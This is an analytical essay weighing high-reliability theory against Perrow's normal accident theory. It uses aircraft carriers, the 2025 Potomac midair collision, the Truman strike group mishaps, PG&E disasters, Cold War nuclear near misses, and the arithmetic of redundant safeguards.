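In April 1987, the Enterprise made its 250,000th arrested landing. Those landings had required about a million engine settings, and there was no recorded case of the ship losing an aircraft because of a wrong one. Experienced deck officers estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven errors that serious in twenty years, and the researchers put the rate at about one per million settings. At that rate, the Enterprise would have had about one on average, so its record was good but not extraordinary. The Navy kept no record of wrong settings that someone had corrected in time, so nobody could say how often the checks had prevented an accident.

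Leveson and colleagues accept that such checks can catch random slips in a loosely coupled system. The checks would not help much against a mistake in the design. For instance, if the official table gave the wrong weight for a new type of aircraft, all twelve listeners would hear the number they expected.

### Who decides when things speed up

Flight operations on a carrier turned out to be much less formal than the constant orders and salutes the researchers had expected from its steep official hierarchy. Officers from different units plan the next day's flying mostly by arguing, in person and by phone, and appeal to a superior only when they deadlock, which is rare. On the flight deck, even the lowest-ranking sailor has a duty to stop operations immediately on seeing certain dangers, without asking anyone. Superiors may criticize the decision afterwards, but they do not punish a sailor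 for being wrong, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right.

La Porte and Consolini describe three patterns of authority in the same organization. In routine work, people follow rank and standard procedures. When the tempo rises, decisions move to the people with the relevant skill and information, whatever their rank. In an emergency, people take up roles they have rehearsed. Roberts adds that managers keep watching their subordinates' decisions but step in only when they see something about to go wrong.

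This is the group's answer to Perrow's dilemma. He assumed that an organization must choose one balance between central and local control, whereas the Berkeley researchers say it can switch between several. The centre also does much of its work beforehand by putting everyone through the same drills, so people who act on their own still do roughly what others expect. Families use a similar rule when someone is reversing a car. Anyone, including a child, can shout "stop", and the driver brakes before asking why.

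Leveson and colleagues object that the sailor can only decide to abort a landing. Aborting makes the aircraft safer because there is usually little other traffic around a carrier, so the sailor does not need to understand the whole system. At a busy airport, the same decision can create a new danger. They mention pilots who aborted a landing and then came too close to an aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Similarly, in the family example, shouting "stop" could be dangerous if the car is on a railway crossing.

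The operators at Three Mile Island had the authority to act on the emergency pumps but knew of no such safe option. Leveson and colleagues point out that operators who ignore procedures sometimes prevent an accident and frequently cause one, and that usually no one can tell which until afterward. Shifting authority therefore works well when there is a safe state that everyone knows. It helps much less in the situation that worried Perrow most, where the right action depends on a combination of failures that nobody understands yet.

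The Berkeley organizations may also never have faced Perrow's dilemma. Leveson and colleagues argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers made it loosely coupled. They divided the sky into sectors, limited what passes between sectors, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct a mistake. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can usually delay planes or send them elsewhere. If so, these organizations avoided tight coupling, and their success does not show that people can manage it.

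This argument gives Perrow little support, however, because he admitted in a footnote that he may have partly inferred how tightly coupled a system was from how often it had accidents. If a good safety record is a reason to call a system loosely coupled, no safe organization could count as evidence against his theory.

### Rewards for admitting mistakes

These practices fail if people hide their errors. *Organizing for High Reliability*, the Field Guide's online summary of a 1999 paper by Karl Weick, Kathleen Sutcliffe and David Obstfeld, describes a sailor who reported losing a tool on an aircraft carrier. His report grounded all the aircraft, because a jet engine can suck in a loose tool. His superiors commended him despite the lost flying time. In another case, an engineer received a bottle of champagne after admitting an expensive mistake.

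Such rewards make sense because the person who made the mistake is often the only one who knows about it. But the rewards also make error counts harder to interpret. The 1999 paper cites 1996 research by Amy Edmondson, who found that better-led hospital nursing units reported more errors than others because their staff were more open about them. Ranking the units by reported errors could therefore have put the best ones last.

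### The five habits

Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld asked what people in these organizations do from moment to moment to stop small errors from growing. They described five habits that together produce what they call mindfulness, a close awareness of detail and the ability to act on it. *Managing the Unexpected*, Weick and Sutcliffe's 2007 book, groups the first three as ways to anticipate trouble and the last two as ways to contain it. The book illustrates the habits with a case in which people lacked them.

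On 4 May 2000, a crew in New Mexico lit a fire to clear 300 acres of Bandelier National Monument of dry vegetation that could feed a larger fire. The fire escaped the next day. Two days after that, winds of up to 50 miles an hour drove it towards the town of Los Alamos, where it destroyed 235 homes and 39 buildings belonging to the national laboratories. The damage came to about a billion dollars.

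The first habit is preoccupation with failure, which means treating a small lapse as a possible symptom of a larger problem. Several such lapses occurred before this fire escaped. Four other planned fires nearby had escaped in the previous two weeks. The crew could not put out the inner edge of the first strip they burned, which suggested the fire was more active than they had expected. Around midnight, the leader sent exhausted firefighters home, leaving six people on the mountain. Each problem got a small response, such as a few phone calls to find more help.

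People with the second habit, reluctance to simplify, distrust neat categories and look for evidence that they are wrong. The crew's leader had rated the difficulty of the burn on a scale of 1, 2, 3 instead of the correct 1, 3, 5. Someone had posted the wrong scale online, and nobody in five federal agencies had noticed. The burn was rated low to moderate in difficulty, but the correct scale would have made it moderate to high, and the plan would have required more people and possibly a more qualified leader. The planners finished the ratings weeks in advance, and nobody revised them on the day.

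Sensitivity to operations, the third habit, means paying attention to what is happening now rather than to what was planned. The people who listen in on the arresting-gear settings do this, and so do the officers in a carrier's combat centre who are "just watching" while others work and who keep track of colleagues' jobs as well as their own.

The fourth habit, commitment to resilience, means accepting that some surprises will get through. On the carriers, most officers can do several jobs besides their own, and some units normally work below capacity so that they can take over from one that fails. In *Managing the Unexpected*, a short article for managers with the same title as their book, Weick and Sutcliffe advise ordinary companies to build spare capacity by rotating people between positions. It also helps when people who know something about a problem form an informal group to solve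 it, then go back to their usual work.

The fifth is deference to expertise, which the 1999 paper called "underspecification of structures". It is close to the shifting authority that La Porte and Consolini saw. Such deference was missing in New Mexico. The crew's leader, who knew most about the fire, called at three in the morning to ask for twenty fresh firefighters. The dispatcher said that he could not approve the request and would have to ask his supervisor, who came in at seven.

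The fire illustrates the habits well but is weak evidence for them. Weick and Sutcliffe knew how it ended when they looked for warning signs, and crews whose planned burns went well may also have been short of people and used the wrong scale. The habits are also defined so loosely that almost any failure will seem to show that at least one was missing. A fair test would be to rate organizations on the habits first and count their accidents later.

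According to The Field Guide, the 1999 paper makes the stronger claim that mindfulness counteracts the dangers Perrow described by making complexity easier to understand and loosening tight coupling. The claim about complexity is plausible, because Perrow's definition depends partly on what operators can see and understand, and attentive people see more. The claim about coupling is only partly convincing, because alert people can create slack by noticing trouble early but cannot change how fast a steam generator boils dry.

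### What the organizations had going for them

The Berkeley group noted that the organizations it studied had unusually good conditions. They had plenty of money for constant training, which uses up fuel and time at sea, and for spare capacity, which means paying for people and equipment that may not be busy. The two weeks cut from one carrier's training show how quickly savings could affect safety. The group also suggested that a demanding combined exercise had contributed to the Enterprise running aground off San Diego.

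The organizations also understood their technology unusually well, working with what La Porte and Consolini called "nearly full knowledge" of the technical side of their operations. That knowledge must have been spread across many people, because Rochlin and colleagues doubted that any one person in the Navy was familiar with every task on a carrier. When the Carl Vinson tried to introduce a computer system that needed almost complete information about the ship's operations, collecting that information was nearly impossible.

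The technology was fairly stable too. Leveson and colleagues say that air traffic control had barely changed in thirty years, and that aircraft carriers had gone through only a few major changes in about seventy-five. They argue that most companies cannot copy this stability because they have to introduce new products and processes to compete. They add that most risky systems are also far from fully understood, and that if they were, standard safety engineering would deal with much of the danger. They attribute the stability of air traffic control to repeated failures to introduce new technology safely, and say that the lack of change has brought the system close to gridlock.

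Another condition was that people agreed on the goals. La Porte and Consolini found that leaders gave priority to both safety and performance, and that nobody seriously disputed this. Leveson and colleagues reply that agreement is easy when safety is close to being the mission. Air traffic control exists largely to keep aircraft apart, and a carrier in peacetime can cancel flying in bad weather without serious consequences. By contrast, before the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA gave shuttle employees a screensaver that counted down the seconds to a construction deadline for the space station.

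This objection is fair for air traffic control but somewhat overstated for the carriers. According to the 1987 article, flight operations had the greatest tension between safety and efficiency of all the activities the group studied. Carriers take on as many aircraft as they can because they may need them in combat, though a less crowded deck would be safer. The article also describes the Navy as a "can-do" organization that hates to admit it is not ready. But peacetime does ease these pressures, and the group did not observe the carriers in wartime.

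The remaining condition was close public scrutiny. Rochlin's criteria for the category, which Roberts later listed, include that outsiders notice and criticize any decline in safety or service almost immediately. The organization must also stay reliable to be allowed to continue, and it cannot learn by trial and error because its first error might end it. Bourrier thinks later users of the term have forgotten the condition of public scrutiny. They apply the term to anyone who runs a risky operation, although the public does not demand failure-free work from most of them.

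### Choosing cases that had succeeded

Leveson and colleagues object more fundamentally that the researchers selected organizations for their success and then looked for reasons. Finding that nearly all hundred-year-olds drank tea would not show that tea lengthens life, because many people who died at sixty drank it too. To show that shifting authority or constant checking prevents accidents, the Berkeley group would have needed to look for the same practices in similar organizations with poor records.

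Roberts accepts much of this. In 2018, she wrote that most research on high reliability still begins by picking organizations that seem reliable. She also says that the team knew little of the organizations' histories, so it may have recorded practices that no longer served a purpose. She illustrates this with a story, probably a legend, about an officer inspecting a gun crew shortly before the Second World War. He noticed that one soldier always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran of the previous war explained that the soldier in that position used to hold the horses.

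Engineering is one rival explanation for the carriers' record. Flight Safety Australia gives Navy figures showing that 776 naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and only seven in 2015. These totals aren't adjusted for how many aircraft the Navy had or how much they flew. Even so, part of the fall probably came from better equipment. After the war, the Navy introduced angled decks, lights to guide pilots down, and radar control of landings. A researcher who arrived in the 1980s would have found good equipment and good habits together, and could not easily have separated their effects.

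Comparing similar organizations is a better method. Bourrier studied four nuclear plants, including Diablo Canyon, and found that workers often informally adjusted the rules at some plants and rarely did at others. She traced the difference to how each plant organized the work. Her finding is about rule-bending, not accidents, but it shows that organizations running similar technology can differ in ways that may matter for safety.

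The Berkeley researchers replied that critics had misread their aims. They said they were describing how some organizations pursue reliability and had never promised that these organizations were immune to accidents. Rochlin called the label "high reliability" unfortunate because it suggested that the group had measured its cases against an absolute standard, and he preferred "reliability-seeking". He also wrote that the purpose of the research was not to make things work better, and La Porte said that an academic's job was to understand these organizations, not to design them.

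The reply is convincing on immunity. In the 1987 article, the group estimated how often serious errors happened and said only that the organizations "appeared" to succeed. These organizations later had several accidents, but an accident alone does not refute a description of how they worked in the 1980s. However, the group also said in the article that it had identified "causal factors" behind the carriers' performance, and it warned the Navy about the risks of cutting time at sea. Supporting those causal claims would require the comparisons that the group did not make.

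Others have since turned the description into advice. According to *What do we really know about HROs?*, a review of fatal accidents commissioned by the Queensland government recommended that the state's mines and quarries adopt the principles of high-reliability theory. It costs a mine fairly little to start rewarding people who report mistakes, but it is much harder to get a carrier's training budget or the freedom to cancel a day's work whenever conditions look bad.

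## What later happened to the organizations held up as models

The Berkeley researchers did most of their fieldwork in the 1980s. Since then, air traffic control, the Navy's carriers and Pacific Gas and Electric have all had serious accidents. The official accident investigations show whether the practices and conditions the researchers admired were still in place.

### The collision near Reagan National Airport

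On 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard the two aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates such accidents, described the collision in *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) as the country's deadliest aviation accident since November 2001.

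The helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the river's east bank with a ceiling of 200 feet. The route passed under the approach to runway 33 at Reagan National Airport. Jennifer Homendy, head of the NTSB, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that a helicopter flying at the ceiling over the bank would be about 75 feet below a plane on that approach. The usual rule required them to be 500 feet apart vertically or a mile and a half apart laterally. Army pilots assumed that the route kept them clear of airliners if they stayed low enough, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had not designed it for that purpose.

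The airport relied instead on "visual separation". Once a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft, that pilot becomes responsible for avoiding it, and no minimum distance applies. This let controllers handle far more traffic than the usual spacing would have allowed.

That evening, a controller asked the jet's crew to switch to runway 33 to make room between arrivals. Two minutes before the collision, he told the helicopter crew about a jet "circling" to that runway, but radio interference cut out the word "circling". The instructor on the helicopter replied that he had the jet in sight. Five airplanes were approaching in the dark, and he may have picked out the wrong one or none at all. Another Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered before he had seen the traffic, and according to Homendy's account, this pilot probably had the same habit.

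About twenty seconds before the collision, the controller asked again whether the crew could see the jet, and then told them to pass behind it. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds during that instruction, blocking the words "pass behind that". The aircraft collided at about 278 feet. The helicopter was above the route's ceiling, and the Army had not made its pilots aware of how inaccurate their altimeters could be.

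The controller was also handling both helicopters and airplanes. The tower had enough staff to give the helicopters their own controller, but the supervisor had left the positions combined. The controller had felt "a little overwhelmed" with ten aircraft some minutes earlier, and he had twelve about ninety seconds before the collision. Helicopters and airplanes used separate radio frequencies, so neither crew could hear what the other told him.

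Several defences should have caught the mistake, but most depended on the helicopter crew having seen the right aircraft. The controller turned to other traffic because the instructor had said he could see the jet. The jet's crew could hear the controller's side of the conversation, which would have reassured them if they were listening. Their collision alarm announced "traffic", but below 900 feet it was designed not to tell pilots to climb or descend, to avoid false alarms. The tower's own alarm had sounded during 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous half hour. One mistaken report therefore weakened several defences at once, much like a common-cause failure.

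### Warnings from the people who knew most

The FAA had radar data that showed the danger, but it did not count the close encounters until after the accident. Between January 2018 and February 2025, helicopters on Route 4 or the adjoining Route 1 came within 1,000 feet of airplanes 4,067 times. In 348 of those encounters, almost one a week, they came within 500 feet. Pilots filed 85 reports of close calls between helicopters and airplanes near the airport from February 2020 to October 2024.

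Local controllers had recognized the danger without the count. After a near miss in almost the same place in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing that part of Route 4, and repeated the proposal in later years. Members recalled that senior managers never explained why they had not acted. The group also asked the FAA to mark the most dangerous places on the helicopter chart as "hotspots". The FAA refused, partly because it used that term for places on the ground. In 2023, the radar facility that fed aircraft to the airport asked for fewer arrivals per hour, but the request went no further because it was "too political".

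Some of the conditions for high reliability had clearly lapsed. Leveson and colleagues had credited the safety of air traffic control to generous spacing and to reserving different parts of the sky for different kinds of aircraft. The FAA had given up both on this stretch of river. Deference to expertise remained only in a limited form, since managers trusted controllers to cope with a bad layout but did not let them change it. The tower's operations manager said they would "just make it work". Controllers still filed about forty confidential reports of problems a year, so the failure was mainly in what happened to those reports.

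On Perrow's strict definition, the accident came from a foreseeable hazard that the FAA left alone, so it was not a system accident. Nobody could have predicted that a lost word, a blocked instruction, an altimeter error and an overloaded controller would combine within two minutes. But the two paths were 75 feet apart, so almost any small error could cause a collision, and controllers had warned of this at that location. The NTSB puts the placement of the route first in its account of the probable cause in *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter*. The accident still supports Perrow's view that tight coupling turns small faults into large ones.

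The FAA closed that part of Route 4 in March 2025, but the NTSB rejected the agency's answers to 11 of 33 recommendations, Shepardson (2026) reports in *US NTSB says one-third of FAA answers to safety recommendations are ‘unacceptable’*. One dispute is over equipment that receives position signals from nearby aircraft. This equipment could have warned the jet's pilots 59 seconds before the collision, but the FAA had not committed to requiring it. By mid-September 2026, the House and Senate had passed separate safety bills but had not agreed on one.

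### A carrier group under fire

The aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts deployed from September 2024 to May 2025 and spent much of that time fighting the Houthis, an armed group in Yemen. The strike group lost three fighter jets, and the carrier hit a merchant ship, though nobody died. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) summarizes the Navy's findings.

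The first jet was lost to friendly fire on 22 December 2024, when the cruiser Gettysburg mistook fighters returning to the carrier for cruise missiles and fired at two of them. One crew ejected before the missile hit. According to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, the other missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

The cruiser had several ways to tell friend from enemy, and most of them were working badly that night. Its electronic identification system had failed, and the people on watch did not know. The data link that shared aircraft positions had been dropping out for weeks. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) adds that a helicopter landing on the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage, the radar on an early-warning aircraft overhead was faulty,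 and the watch was changing shift. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) says commanders saw the danger too late to use "Bittersweet", the Navy's code word for possible friendly fire.

The crew had also practised little with the rest of the group. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with it, and a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a planned ten-day joint exercise to two days. The Navy's summary also mentions a "lack of forceful backup", meaning people did not challenge a decision firmly enough. The Berkeley group had admired the opposite habit on carriers, where even the lowest-ranking sailor could stop flight operations.

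Of the accidents in this section, the shootdown comes closest to a system accident. Several faults hid one another, and the crew believed they had very little time. But many of the faults were known, and the investigators concluded that people at several levels could have prevented the shootdown. They put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent" (quoted in Breaking Defense, *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG*, 2025). Perrow distrusted such verdicts after Three Mile Island, but these investigators at least claimed to judge the captain by the information he had when he fired.

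The collision, on 12 February 2025, is much easier to classify, because the hazard was familiar and the Navy called the accident avoidable. The carrier was doing 19 knots through crowded water near Port Said, Egypt, well above the planned speed, with a tired crew and what investigators called a "just get it done" atmosphere. An admiral wrote that an impact 100 feet further forward would probably have broken into a compartment where 120 sailors were asleep. Investigators compared the accident with two destroyer collisions in 2017 that killed 17 sailors, after which the Navy had promised to deal with overwork and poor training.

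The second jet rolled out of the hangar on 28 April, when the carrier turned sharply to avoid a missile. Sailors had just removed the chains and wheel chocks to move the aircraft, its brakes failed, and the deck was slippery because the non-skid coating had worn away. The Navy also blamed poor communication between the bridge and the hangar. According to the summary, everyone acted within standard procedures, which resembles Perrow's ideal case of an accident where nobody does anything seriously wrong. But designers could have foreseen most of this sequence, because a ship under missile attack can be expected to turn and an unchained aircraft can be expected to roll.

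The third loss is the most relevant to the original fieldwork because it involved the arresting gear, whose settings the Berkeley researchers had seen many people check. On 6 May, one of these machines failed because a washer was missing from a shock absorber. The cable gave way, and a $60 million jet went into the sea. The part may have failed days or weeks earlier, but the crew missed it during maintenance the day before and in checks that day. The Navy listed poor maintenance, too few people, limited knowledge and insufficient training among the causes. This was a component failure accident, and double-checking the weight settings would not have revealed the missing washer.

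### How much did the war matter?

Critics had warned that the carriers' peacetime record might not carry over to war. Leveson and colleagues raised this in 2009, and Dulac and colleagues did so more explicitly in 2011. They wrote that a carrier in wartime has to serve the goals of a larger operation, including speed, and that the safety of people, aircraft and even the ship may no longer come first. They said they had found no figures comparing accident rates in peace and war.

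The Truman's deployment largely supports them. The Gettysburg's crew expected missiles because the Houthis were firing them, and the second jet would not have rolled away if the carrier had not needed to turn. The Navy also said that combat conditions had strained the arresting gear crew.

But war explains only part of the record. The carrier was not under attack when it hit the merchant ship. The shortage of refuelling ships that cut the joint exercise was on the American east coast, and a senior official told reporters that the Navy had 18,000 unfilled positions at sea. These are failures of money, staffing and training, which the Berkeley group had listed among the things reliability depends on.

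One bad deployment is also weak evidence about the accident rate without the number of flights. Three losses from one strike group look high against Flight Safety Australia's figure of seven naval aircraft destroyed in all of 2015, but a fair comparison would also need the number of landings, the amount of combat and the losses of other strike groups. Some of these events may not count as accidents under Perrow's definition, since flying resumed within hours of the third loss.

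### Pacific Gas and Electric

The power company had the deadliest later record, but mostly in work the researchers had not studied. *Organizing for Reliability* describes the research as starting with three complex subunits rather than whole organizations. At this company, the group studied electricity operations and the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant.

On 9 September 2010, one of the company's gas pipelines exploded in San Bruno, a suburb of San Francisco. The explosion and fire killed eight people and destroyed 38 homes. The NTSB's 2011 report traced the rupture to a badly welded seam in a piece of pipe that the company had installed in 1956. Company records described the pipe as seamless. On the day of the explosion, electrical work at a gas terminal about forty miles away disrupted the pressure controls. The pressure rose, and the weld failed even though the pressure stayed below the permitted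 maximum. The company took 95 minutes to stop the flow of gas.

The link between electrical work in one city and an explosion in another is the kind of interaction that interested Perrow. But a sound pipe would have held, and a pressure test, from which regulators had exempted older pipelines, would probably have exposed the bad weld. The main cause was therefore a foreseeable defect that the company had not looked for properly.

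The Camp Fire began on 8 November 2018, when a worn metal hook broke on one of the company's transmission towers in northern California. The live line came loose, and hot metal set fire to the dry vegetation below. The fire killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. The Butte County district attorney's 2020 report found that the hook had been in use for about 97 years, and state regulators found that nobody had climbed the tower for a detailed inspection since at least 2001. The company pleaded guilty to 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter. This was a clear case of a component failure accident, because the fire followed predictably from the broken hook.

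In both disasters, the company lacked the nearly complete knowledge of its technology that La Porte and Consolini had considered typical of their cases. It did not know what kind of pipe it had under San Bruno or how worn the hooks were on its old tower in the canyon. Close outside scrutiny was also missing. Federal inspectors work full-time at every American nuclear plant, but nobody was watching the tower.

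San Bruno is not fair evidence against the original research, because the gas business was a separate operation. The Camp Fire is a slightly harder case, since the line belonged to the grid that the company's controllers ran. Still, a controller can see whether a line is carrying power but not whether a hook is wearing thin. Other people inspected and replaced the hooks, and the researchers had not claimed that they did it well.

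Diablo Canyon itself has had no serious accident since its two reactors started up in the mid-1980s. That is consistent with what the researchers saw there, but about 80 reactor-years are too few to rule out a yearly risk of a serious accident as high as a few per cent per reactor.

The company's history suggests that high reliability is a property of particular units rather than whole firms. Its nuclear plant and gas pipelines shared senior management for years but had very different inspectors, records and budgets, and the pipelines were far from reliable.

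### Taking the label away

A supporter of high-reliability theory can reasonably say that these accidents confirm it. The Truman group was short of training and spare capacity, and the FAA ignored its own controllers for more than a decade. If organizations have accidents after they lose these safeguards, the theory has survived a test. The best evidence for this is the Berkeley group's 1987 warning to the Navy about cutting time at sea, because the researchers gave it before they knew the outcome.

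Most of the other matches come from hindsight. The NTSB approved 74 findings about the Washington collision, and at least one was likely to resemble a lapse in one of Weick and Sutcliffe's five habits. If supporters call an organization highly reliable until it has an accident, and then say it had already stopped being reliable, no accident can count against the theory.

The original claim about air traffic control covered only aircraft under "positive control". Before the collision over the Potomac, the controller had passed responsibility for separation to the helicopter crew, so a defender could argue that the claim still holds. This might be technically correct, but it would be little comfort to passengers, who cannot choose which method keeps other aircraft away from them.

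Roberts's early test counts catastrophes that could have happened but did not, so each narrow escape improves an organization's score. Homendy reports that airplanes and helicopters near the airport came within about a mile of each other horizontally and 400 feet vertically some 390 times a month between October 2021 and December 2024. That is about 15,000 encounters without a collision, so the airport would have come close to qualifying as highly reliable a month before the collision that killed 67 people.

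Researchers could avoid this problem by fixing the label in advance, but they would also have to count the places where conditions lapsed and no accident followed. Such cases are probably common. A Navy officer said that the identification fault on the Gettysburg existed "across the board", and more than thirty warships had taken part in the fighting. Most of them presumably had the same fault but did not fire at their own aircraft.

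These accidents support Perrow's theory less than they might seem to. The Washington collision, San Bruno and the Camp Fire together killed 160 people, but none was a system accident by his strict definition. In each case somebody knew about the hazard or could have found it by ordinary inspection. The accidents are evidence that even organizations with excellent reputations neglect known dangers, but not that complexity made the accidents inevitable.

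### The airline record

The long-run safety record of American airlines is strong evidence against the more pessimistic reading of Perrow, who classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled. A crash near Buffalo killed 50 people in February 2009. American passenger airlines then had no crash that killed more than one passenger until the Washington collision almost sixteen years later, and they made well over 100 million flights in that time. In 2018 the FAA reported that deaths per 100 million passengers had fallen by 95% in twenty years.

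This is consistent with the claim that an accident will happen eventually, as one did, but it contradicts the idea that better design and organization cannot make accidents in such a system very rare. Even including the Washington collision, there has been less than one such disaster per 100 million flights since the Buffalo crash.

It is less clear how much of the credit should go to high-reliability practices. Airlines encouraged pilots to report mistakes and shared safety data, much as the Berkeley group would have recommended. But engineers also added automatic warnings of nearby traffic and approaching ground, which loosened the coupling by giving pilots more time. These changes overlapped, so the fall in deaths cannot show how much each contributed.

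The record also counts deaths and leaves out near misses. Nearly all of the 348 encounters in which aircraft came within 500 feet of each other near Reagan National happened during the sixteen good years, but the national accident statistics did not reflect them.

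## Backups and near misses in the control of nuclear weapons

Nobody has ever detonated a nuclear weapon by accident or started a nuclear war by mistake, so anyone who studies nuclear weapons accidents has to rely on near misses. Scott Sagan, the political scientist who cast the two theories as rivals, wanted to know how much that record reflected actual safety. For *The Limits of Safety* (1993), he spent several years getting American military documents declassified and looking for near misses.

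### A test meant to favour the optimists

Sagan drew opposing predictions from the two theories and checked them against the history of the American arsenal. In a passage quoted in Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations*, he describes as plausible the Berkeley school's assumption that well-designed organizations "can compensate for well-known human frailties". The table gives the main predictions in simplified form.

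| | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| **Priorities** | Leaders can put safety first | Safety always competes with other goals |
| **Backups** | They make the system safer | They add complexity, hide faults and encourage risk |
| **Training** | Constant drills prepare people for trouble | Nobody can rehearse what nobody has imagined |
| **Learning** | Organizations learn from errors and near misses | Blame and bad reporting get in the way |

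Scott Sagan expected nuclear weapons to be a favourable case for high-reliability theory. Political leaders cared intensely about avoiding an accident, and the military had plenty of money. It could also isolate its people from civilian life, drill them and demand obedience. If organizations could not prevent dangerous mistakes under these conditions, they would probably do worse elsewhere.

This is a sensible design, but the arsenal was a less favourable case for high-reliability theory than it looks. Nuclear operations were secret and the weapons changed every few years in the 1950s and 1960s, so the arsenal lacked the public scrutiny and stable technology of the Berkeley cases. The most important outcome also favoured the optimists, since no accidental nuclear explosion occurred. Sagan therefore had to argue from how close the system had come to one.

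### False alarms during the Cuban missile crisis

In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba and put its forces on high alert. On the night of 25 October, a guard at a military site in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for a person. Officers had warned of Soviet saboteurs, so he shot at it and set off an alarm, which also rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, a wiring fault instead triggered the alarm that ordered pilots to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun and started down the runway in fighters armed with nuclear missiles. Someone at the base had meanwhile checked with Duluth, and an officer drove onto the runway flashing his headlights to stop them.

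A phone call and a quick-thinking driver stopped this incident. The fighters were there to shoot down bombers, so the most likely disaster was that they would mistakenly attack an American aircraft. That would have been terrible, but far short of nuclear war.

Three days later, a false alarm reached the North American Air Defense Command (NORAD), which was responsible for warning of an attack. The Air Force had hurriedly set up radar coverage of Cuba because its main warning stations faced north. Shortly before 9 a.m., operators at one of these radars reported a missile heading for Tampa, Florida, with impact expected at 9:02. They had been running a test tape that simulated an attack from Cuba when a real satellite appeared on their screens.

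Two backups should have caught the mistake. Another facility normally told the operators when satellites would pass, but it had taken on other work during the crisis. Neighbouring radars could have shown that there was no missile, but they were not operating. The alarm ended when 9:02 passed without an explosion.

The two missing backups support Sagan's pessimism. But the officers at NORAD could also risk waiting, because one missile could not have destroyed the American forces. The size and spread of the arsenal gave them what Perrow calls slack. The same alarm would have been much more dangerous if it had shown hundreds of missiles, or if the United States had owned only a few bombs on one airfield.

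Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's account of another incident, which nobody on the American side stopped. An Atlas long-range missile was ready for a test launch at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California when the alert began. Crews fitted other missiles at the base with nuclear warheads, but launched this one on schedule on 26 October. Apparently nobody asked how the Soviet Union would interpret the launch. The Soviet Union had no satellites that could detect a launch at the time, so it may never have noticed.

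### The bomber over Thule

In Sagan's most important case, a safeguard created a new danger. The United States had a warning radar at Thule in north-west Greenland, under the path of any Soviet missiles heading for North America. If commanders lost contact with the radar, they would not know whether a cable had broken or the Soviet Union had destroyed the base. They therefore added two backups. Sensors near the base would report a nuclear explosion, and a B-52 bomber circled overhead so that its crew could radio what they saw.

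The B-52 that crashed in Greenland carried four hydrogen bombs, each yielding up to 1.45 megatons, according to *How a B-52 Crash in Greenland Became One of the Cold War's Worst Nuclear Accidents* (2026). *The Airborne Alert Program Over Greenland* reports that four to eight nuclear bombs were continuously in the airspace over Greenland for almost a decade.

On 21 January 1968, about six hours into a flight, the crew drew extra hot air from the engines to warm the cabin. The air set fire to foam cushions that one of them had put by a heating vent under a seat. The crew used up their extinguishers, smoke filled the cockpit and the electrical power failed. Six of the seven men ejected and survived. The aircraft passed over the base, turned and hit the sea ice about seven and a half miles away. The conventional explosives in all four bombs went off and scattered plutonium over the ice, but there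 was no nuclear explosion.

Sagan considers what would have happened if the bomber had hit the radar instead. Commanders would have lost contact with the radar and the aircraft at the same time. If the crash had also caused even a small nuclear explosion, the sensors would have detected it, and all three sources would have indicated a Soviet attack. The bomber, which was meant to serve as a backup for the radar, could therefore have caused a false warning.

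The aircraft missed the base by luck, since nobody was flying it. The bombs' design probably explains why none of them produced a nuclear explosion. Even if the aircraft had hit the base and a bomb had produced a nuclear explosion, other radars would have detected no missiles, and 1968 was a calmer time than October 1962. Sagan shows convincingly that the backup created a new way for a war to start, but he cannot show that a war was likely to start that way.

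The day after the crash, the Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, ordered nuclear weapons off its airborne alert aircraft. A monitoring flight in 1969 carried none. The change removed the hazard and kept the useful part of the backup, the monitoring. Leveson and colleagues accuse Perrow of neglecting this kind of remedy.

### What a second safeguard is worth

Suppose a weapon has two safeguards, each of which fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of the time, or once in 10,000 times.

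Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a fire. That cause strikes 0.1% of the time. Each safeguard also fails independently 0.9% of the time, and these failures coincide 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of the time. In total, both safeguards fail about 0.00108 of the time, or once in 925. The second safeguard is still worth having, because one alone would fail once in 100. But multiplying the two overall failure rates makes the pair look almost eleven times safer than it is.

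A third safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, lowering the chance that all of them fail together from one in 925 to about one in 1,000. Reducing the share of failures that have a common cause from a tenth to a hundredth would help much more, since the original pair would then fail together only about once in 5,000 times. Making two backups more different from each other is usually better than adding a third of the same kind.

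In *When Failure is an Option*, the sociologist John Downer (2009) explains why engineers depend so heavily on multiplying failure probabilities. American regulators require that a critical aircraft system fail no more than once in a billion hours. Testing one unit for that long would take about 114,000 years. Manufacturers instead show that each part is fairly reliable and multiply the parts' failure probabilities, a method that depends on the assumption that the parts fail independently.

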